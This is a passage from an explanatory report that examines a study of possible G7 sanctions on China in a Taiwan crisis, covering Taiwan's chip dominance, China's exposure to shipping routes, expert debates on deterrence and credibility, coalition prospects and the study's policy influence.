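The 92 percent comes from an April 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group and covers chips below 10 nanometres. Nanometre labels mark generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The 62 percent is a share of production capacity in 2024, based partly on later research by the same two organisations, and Bloomberg Economics does not specify which generations it counts as cutting-edge. The drop may partly reflect new factories elsewhere and partly a different definition. TSMC's commercial position did not weaken, as its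 share of the contract chipmaking market rose from 60 to 64 percent in 2024, according to Vision of Humanity. Bloomberg Economics puts that share at 70 percent.

The 92 percent figure also appears as a share of US purchases rather than of world capacity. When Gina Raimondo was US commerce secretary, she told a House hearing that the United States bought 92 percent of its leading-edge chips from TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *China seizing TSMC would be 'devastating' for U.S. economy, Commerce Secretary says*. *How Much Trade Transits the Taiwan Strait?*, by Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, still puts Taiwan's share of "the most cutting-edge chips" at over 90 percent. Both that figure and the 62 percent could be correct if the phrase covers only the newest generation or two.

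Under Bloomberg's proportional rule, a 92 percent share would mean that a blockade cuts advanced electronics production by about 90 percent instead of 60 percent.

An average share also hides large differences between products. Bloomberg's industry analysts estimate that a war could cost Apple more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, because only Taiwan makes the processors iPhones need. They expect PC makers to lose 30 to 40 percent of revenue, since Intel supplies over 70 percent of PC processors and might fill some of the gap.

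### Chipmaking outside Taiwan

TSMC is building more of its advanced factories abroad. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, raising the total to $265 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the added money would probably pay for four or more plants, with timing that depends on the market.

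The next addition is TSMC's second Arizona factory. The company has finished the building, is installing equipment and expects volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report and transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. A second factory in Japan should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas.

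But Taiwan is expanding too, and it gets the newest technology first. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and is increasing output in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. When its second Arizona factory opens, its Taiwanese factories will have been making chips a generation more advanced for nearly two years. Over the next several years, the company plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas for advanced chips and packaging, the stage that turns finished chips into usable components. Wei said in July that developing a new generation of chip technology and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years.

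These plans will do little to reduce the world's exposure before 2028, and their effect after that will vary by industry. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen cars at risk in 2026, falling to about 1 million in 2030 as advanced production grows in the United States and Europe. Buyers of the newest processors for phones and AI will have fewer alternatives than carmakers.

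Factories abroad also depend partly on Taiwan. In Bloomberg's war case, the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging reduces production elsewhere too. Business that relies on TSMC also keeps growing. The company expects revenue to rise about 44 percent in 2026, and high-performance computing, the segment that includes AI processors, brought in 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter. The cost of losing Taiwan's advanced chips could therefore rise even if its share of them falls.

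### China's exposure at sea

China would also lose chips in a blockade. It is the world's largest electronics exporter and largest car producer, which helps explain why its estimated GDP loss is nearly three times that of the United States. It also depends on the waters that a conflict would disrupt.

*Troubled Straits*, a July 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, including 33 percent of China's imports and 16 percent of its exports. Less of China's trade, about $963 billion, passed through the Strait of Malacca, which has long worried Chinese officials because it is the main route for their oil. The estimates combine trade statistics, ship-tracking data and a model of shipping routes.

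Raw materials such as oil, coal and ores make up about three quarters of the value of goods bound for China through the Taiwan Strait, according to Funaiole and colleagues. Over half of all voyages through the strait are between Chinese ports, and moving those goods by road instead could cost much more. CSIS estimates that trucking goods from Guangzhou to Tianjin costs about three times as much as shipping them.

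The $1.3 trillion overlaps with the trade behind the $3 trillion estimate, and much of it could continue by other routes. Ships from outside the region could sail east of Taiwan and reach China through the Miyako Strait, between Japanese islands, although hostile navies might intercept them there. China could also close the Taiwan Strait only to foreign vessels, since nearly half of the cargo ships and tankers that use it fly the Chinese flag.

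China would bear the cost of any shipping detours even if the G7 imposed no sanctions. Bloomberg Economics includes shipping disruption only in its war scenario, so in a blockade this cost would add to the 8.9 percent of GDP it estimates China would lose.

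## Whether sanctions would deter China

Deterrence depends on what Beijing believes the G7 would do, which trade and banking statistics cannot measure. For this part of the study, Vest and Kratz relied on interviews, the Russian precedent and their own reasoning.

### What the participants said

There was near consensus that sanctions would follow an attempt to seize Taiwan, but less agreement about milder crises. Vest and Kratz think every G7 government might see a military quarantine as crossing a line. But much of China's pressure on Taiwan falls in the "grey zone", meaning coercion that is often ambiguous and stays below open conflict. The roundtables showed that G7 members differ in how much of this they would tolerate. European experts said the G7 would find it harder to agree if Washington or Taipei seemed to have provoked the crisis.

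Participants also disagreed about whether to state red lines openly. Some argued that a threat works only if Beijing knows which actions would bring consequences and what those would be. Others feared that precise red lines would show Beijing what it could do without being punished and which assets to protect first. If the G7 promised sanctions for turning ships away from Taiwan, for example, China might delay them with long inspections instead. According to Vest and Kratz, some G7 members had already told China that actions short of an invasion could bring economic countermeasures.

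Taiwan's government might not want sanctions. The island's economy depends heavily on trade with China, and the government might prefer to calm the crisis. Vest and Kratz expect the G7 would struggle to agree on sanctions that Taiwan did not fully support.

Some governments would also need new legal powers. The EU, for instance, lacked the authority to stop other countries from re-exporting restricted goods to Russia. And sanctions would hurt countries outside the G7, especially those that sell commodities to China or owe debts in dollars. Vest and Kratz suggest lending them dollars and extending or forgiving loans.

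This evidence has limits beyond the participants' anonymity. The organisers chose whom to invite. They held the roundtables in the United States, the EU and Britain, so Taiwan's views, which the study calls crucial, came mostly from outsiders. Officials are also poor at predicting what their governments will do in an emergency, as the freeze of Russia's reserves showed. Most importantly, the participants could only guess at Xi Jinping's thinking, though they could describe the G7's.

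### The credibility problem

The study mainly argues that sanctions the G7 could easily bear would barely hurt China, and that any severe enough to hurt China badly would also do great damage to the G7. Beijing therefore has good reason to doubt that the G7 would carry out its most severe threats.

How much a threat of sanctions deters Beijing depends on how likely Beijing thinks the sanctions are, as well as on how much they would cost. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 90 percent chance of small sanctions that would cost it $10 billion and a 2 percent chance of bank sanctions that would cost it $500 billion. The expected costs are $9 billion and $10 billion, so the threat of bank sanctions deters little more than the threat of small ones. If Beijing came to see a 20 percent chance of the bank sanctions, their expected cost would rise to $100 billion.

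The study offers a partial solution: target industries such as aerospace, where China depends more on the sanctioning countries than they depend on China. This would still have economic costs. Vest and Kratz also warn that broad export bans could increase public support for the Chinese government.

The argument assumes that G7 governments would be as cautious in a crisis as they are now. In 2022, however, the West imposed stronger sanctions on Russia than it had threatened, as the economist Gerard DiPippo notes in *Deterrence First*, a CSIS essay from that year. Some governments had not believed that Putin would invade, many probably expected Ukraine to lose quickly, and few foresaw how angry their voters would be. An attack on Taiwan could similarly make G7 governments accept costs that now look prohibitive, but the resulting sanctions could not deter China unless it expected them beforehand.

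Vest and Kratz conclude that sanctions can only supplement military and diplomatic deterrence. They recommend that the G7 coordinate privately with Taiwan and privately tell China how far the G7 would go. They also recommend including the rest of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, in talks. They say governments should study where China's dependence is most one-sided and prepare the legal basis for sanctions now, for instance by drafting US executive orders and strengthening EU export controls.

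The last two recommendations in "Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis" are to keep talking to Beijing and to assure it that the G7 does not want to change Taiwan's status. Assurances matter because the threat of sanctions gives China a reason to hold back only if it expects to avoid them by doing so. If Beijing thought sanctions were coming anyway, it would have less to lose by acting against Taiwan.

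### What Beijing already expects

DiPippo and his colleague Jude Blanchette also argue in CSIS's *Sunk Costs* that Chinese analysts already assume the United States would impose sanctions in a Taiwan crisis, and that China's leaders probably do too. If so, the leaders have already counted some of the cost, and repeating the threat would do little more to deter them. To change their minds during a crisis, sanctions would have to come earlier and be harsher than they expect. But G7 governments would find it hardest to agree on severe sanctions early, because critics could accuse them of causing the economic crisis they wanted to prevent.

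DiPippo and Blanchette therefore think sanctions work better as a standing deterrent to a crisis than as a way to stop one. Once fighting began, Xi might see failure as a bigger threat to his rule than any economic loss. Beijing would also try to win quickly, so that sanctions would look like expensive punishment for something nobody could undo. Putin seems to have reasoned similarly. He invaded expecting a short war, even though his officials reportedly forecast more economic damage from sanctions than Russia went on to suffer.

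Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is more hopeful. In *Hard, fast, and where it hurts* (ECFR, September 2024), Demarais agrees that Beijing has factored in the cost of US sanctions but argues that it has probably not factored in the cost of European ones. Russia similarly failed to anticipate the EU's ban on its seaborne oil, which was the largest cause of a $78.5 billion fall in Russian oil earnings between December 2022 and June 2024. A clear European threat could therefore raise the cost that Beijing expects, whereas another American threat might not.

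Demarais doubts that financial sanctions would provide much of this leverage by 2028. Chinese companies now settle more than half of their cross-border transactions in renminbi. (Vest and Kratz put the renminbi's share of trade at only 23 percent in 2022, but Demarais's figure includes dealings with Hong Kong, so the two probably measure different things.) Nearly 1,600 banks are connected to CIPS, China's payment system, but CIPS still relies partly on SWIFT, so China's protection is incomplete.

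Demarais would instead restrict China's access to European and other G7 markets for consumer goods that buyers could do without for a while. Phones, kettles and other electrical goods sold to these markets make up about 13 percent of Chinese exports, and clothes, shoes, toys and similar goods about 7 percent. Exports are nearly 20 percent of China's GDP, so losing all these sales would directly remove at most about 4 percent of GDP. Bloomberg Economics expects a year-long blockade to cost China more than twice as much, even with much milder trade restrictions. The threat would add most to deterrence if Beijing believed the restrictions would last long after the conflict, as Demarais recommends.

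This reply is hard to apply to the crises in the 2023 study for two reasons. First, Demarais considers an imminent or actual invasion and leaves out smaller steps, which are unlikely to bring serious EU sanctions. Second, Beijing may have left European sanctions out of its calculations because it has good reason to doubt them. All 27 EU members would have to agree, and China could threaten or reward them one by one. Demarais suggests sanctioning a major Chinese state bank before an invasion to show that Europe is serious, but Europe would have to accept large costs at the point when DiPippo and Blanchette expect the most resistance.

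### A slower plan, prepared in advance

In *On Day One*, a Hoover Institution report, Bromley and Freymann (2024) reject the choice between symbolic sanctions and an immediate break with China. They consider immediate decoupling too expensive to be realistic even after an attack on Taiwan, and they argue that neutral countries would organise to resist it.

Bromley and Freymann's alternative is "avalanche decoupling". Washington would leave trade in ordinary goods alone at first, then raise tariffs or tighten quotas over several years until US imports from China reached zero. It would also intervene in currency markets against the renminbi. A new board run with close allies would give other countries economic aid and insure them against Chinese coercion. Those countries could keep trading with China but would have to report accurately the Chinese content of their exports to the United States.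 Bromley and Freymann want Congress to write the legislation in advance and diplomats to explain the plan to Xi.

This would make the threat more believable, because American companies would have time to find other suppliers before most of the costs arrived. The United States bought $427 billion of Chinese goods in 2023, far too much to replace at once. But China would have the same time to adapt, and a later Congress could abandon the plan, which Bromley and Freymann admit would need lasting support from both parties. DiPippo, Blanchette and Demarais all warn that gradual sanctions let the target find ways around them. Their objection is weaker here than for bank sanctions, since a Chinese company can change banks more easily than it can replace the American market. Still, Beijing might accept later losses in exchange for quick control of Taiwan.

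### Why small crises are hard to punish

Vest wrote about deterrence again with Logan Wright, also of Rhodium Group, in a chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* by Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025), a German Marshall Fund report. The chapter compares a failed invasion with a quarantine that lasts several weeks and ends after US warships escort merchant ships through it.

Wright and Vest think economic costs would matter little to a leadership that had already decided on a major war. Bonnie Glaser, who edited the report, adds that Xi might go ahead despite high expected costs if he thought inaction would be worse for him, for example because Taiwan seemed to be separating permanently.

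In a smaller crisis, Beijing would have less to gain and so more reason to care about the economy. China now relies on exports for growth because demand at home is weak. Credit growth averaged about 18 percent a year from 2007 to 2016 and has since halved. Investors could also hurt the economy by withdrawing money, without any decision by the G7. After Russia invaded Ukraine and US interest rates rose, foreign investment in Chinese shares and bonds went from a net inflow of $51 billion a year to an outflow of $289 billion. Wright and Vest argue that the longer other countries could prolong a standoff while denying China its aims, the more likely Beijing would be to back down.

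Taiwan might not hold out long enough for sanctions to take effect. It gets nearly half of its electricity from natural gas and reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply, while foreign companies have enough chips in stock for several weeks. A short quarantine could therefore force concessions from Taiwan before the rest of the world suffered much economic harm, and Wright and Vest doubt that it would lead to coordinated sanctions. They add that sanctions alone could not prevent a blockade, because the effects would come long after Taiwan could no longer resist.

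This view of small crises is more pessimistic than the 2023 study's. Wright and Vest suggest that sanctions could come too late in a quarantine as well as in an invasion, unless Taiwan had larger fuel stocks or the United States escorted ships to the island. In both cases, sanctions would depend on military help or physical preparation to give them time to work.

### Whether the coalition would hold

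All of these proposals except Bromley and Freymann's depend on a broad coalition, which the 2023 study assumed. Two later studies examined countries whose support is less certain. *Avoiding Entanglement*, a sequel by Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council, covers three G20 members outside the G7. For *Whither the Coalition?*, published in August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interviewed officials and experts from three other countries.

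| Country | Studied by | Likely position in a Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rhodium Group | Banks would quietly comply with US sanctions; the government's response would depend on what other countries did |
| South Korea | Rhodium Group | Closest of the first three to the G7, and the most likely to face Chinese retaliation |
| Indonesia | Rhodium Group | Would try to remain nonaligned |
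| Singapore | CNAS | Would try to stay out, but might help enforce US sanctions |
| India | CNAS | Has little economic leverage over China, but could offer diplomatic support |
| Germany | CNAS | Close to the United States, but dependent on exports to China and preoccupied with Russia |

Rhodium Group expects countries' choices to depend on how severe the crisis is. In a moderate crisis, G20 countries would lose less by continuing to trade with China, which would want to appear open to foreign business. If the G7 sanctioned China's large banks, those countries would probably lose less by complying than by defying Washington. The coalition would therefore be weakest in the grey-zone crises where Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council hoped in 2023 that sanctions might matter most. Rhodium Group also expects the G7 itself to be divided over enforcement. Its judgement on South Korea is partly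 out of date, since it relied on the policies of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who lost office in 2025.

People CNAS consulted in all three countries disliked the idea of sanctioning China before an attack, and they quickly became less willing to join a coalition if Taiwan seemed to have started the crisis. European experts had told Vest and Kratz much the same three years earlier, although both studies rely on selected interviews.

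The larger change since 2023 is in the United States. CNAS found that none of the three countries was likely to support severe sanctions without strong American leadership, and people in all three doubted the Trump administration's commitment to Taiwan. US tariffs, threats to allies' sovereignty and the war with Iran had damaged relations. CNAS concluded that weaker alliances make a US-led coalition "substantially less likely". This undercuts the assumption that such a coalition would form, which looked reasonable in 2023, when the G7 had just acted together against Russia.

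Washington could make up for some of the missing support. Foreign companies often obey US sanctions even when their own governments impose none, because they need access to dollars. But CNAS thinks wide compliance would require aggressive enforcement, and the US Treasury's caution towards Chinese banks during the Iran war suggests that Beijing could doubt Washington would go that far. The United States also hasn't usually responded to Chinese pressure on Taiwan with sanctions.

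The G7 faced a milder version of the problem in 2026. In June, China's coast guard began regular patrols east of Taiwan, which Taiwanese officials see as practice for a possible blockade. On 11 November, G7 foreign ministers said China's activities there threatened regional stability, freedom of navigation and shipping safety. According to Reuters' *G7 Foreign Ministers Say China's Actions East of Taiwan Threaten Stability* (2026), this was the group's strongest joint expression of concern about the patrols so far. Beijing accused the ministers of interfering in its internal affairs.

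Reuters mentions no threat of sanctions over Taiwan, and neither does a longer Taiwanese summary by 張 (2026), *G7外長巴黎合體挺台進國際組織 霸氣喊話別動台海*. According to that summary, the ministers promised in a separate, economic part of the declaration to cooperate more closely against economic coercion and on supplies of critical minerals. G7 trade ministers had gone further in May, saying they were ready to act against economic coercion, but Jiji Press' *G7 Ready to Take Actions against Economic Coercion* (2026) links this to China's rare-earth controls.

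The ministers were more direct about Ukraine. In the G7's joint declaration (2026), they discussed sanctions on Russia and said they intended to keep acting against China, Iran and North Korea for helping Russia's war effort. Their milder language on Taiwan might mean they could not agree on a threat, thought patrols did not justify one, or preferred to warn Beijing privately, as Vest and Kratz had recommended.

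### The study's influence

The study's influence is easiest to trace among researchers. The press covered the $3 trillion figure, and the same institutions produced two sequels, one on Chinese retaliation and one on the G20. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS spoke at the launch of the G20 report with Wright and his Rhodium colleague Matt Mingey. CNAS later described its 2026 report as complementary to this work and to a RAND Corporation study of Japan, Australia and Britain.

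Wright and Vest also cite the 2023 study in their German Marshall Fund chapter, somewhat inaccurately, for an estimated "cost" of at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion from a limited escalation. The study estimated value at risk, which Vest, who co-wrote it, here calls a cost. The lower figure resembles Rhodium's earlier blockade estimate.

Evidence that the study changed government policy is much weaker. Vest and Kratz thank current and former officials, including Daleep Singh, who helped design the 2022 sanctions on Russia at the White House, for advice and comments on drafts. The acknowledgements show that people with experience in sanctions policy read the work, but not that they used it. Bromley and Freymann note that in December 2023, six months after publication, a US House committee on China concluded that the United States still had no contingency plan for the economic effects of a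 conflict with China.

The STAND with Taiwan Act of 2023, a bill to require sanctions after an invasion, predates the study, so Congress did not get the idea of mandatory sanctions from it. Such a law is meant to make the threat credible by taking the decision away from the president. But the bill would not have covered a quarantine, and DiPippo and Blanchette doubt that political leaders would bind themselves firmly in advance. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In August 2026, CNAS still had to assume for the sake of analysis that Washington would impose sanctions. It considered US willingness uncertain however severe the crisis, a doubt that a binding law would have much reduced.
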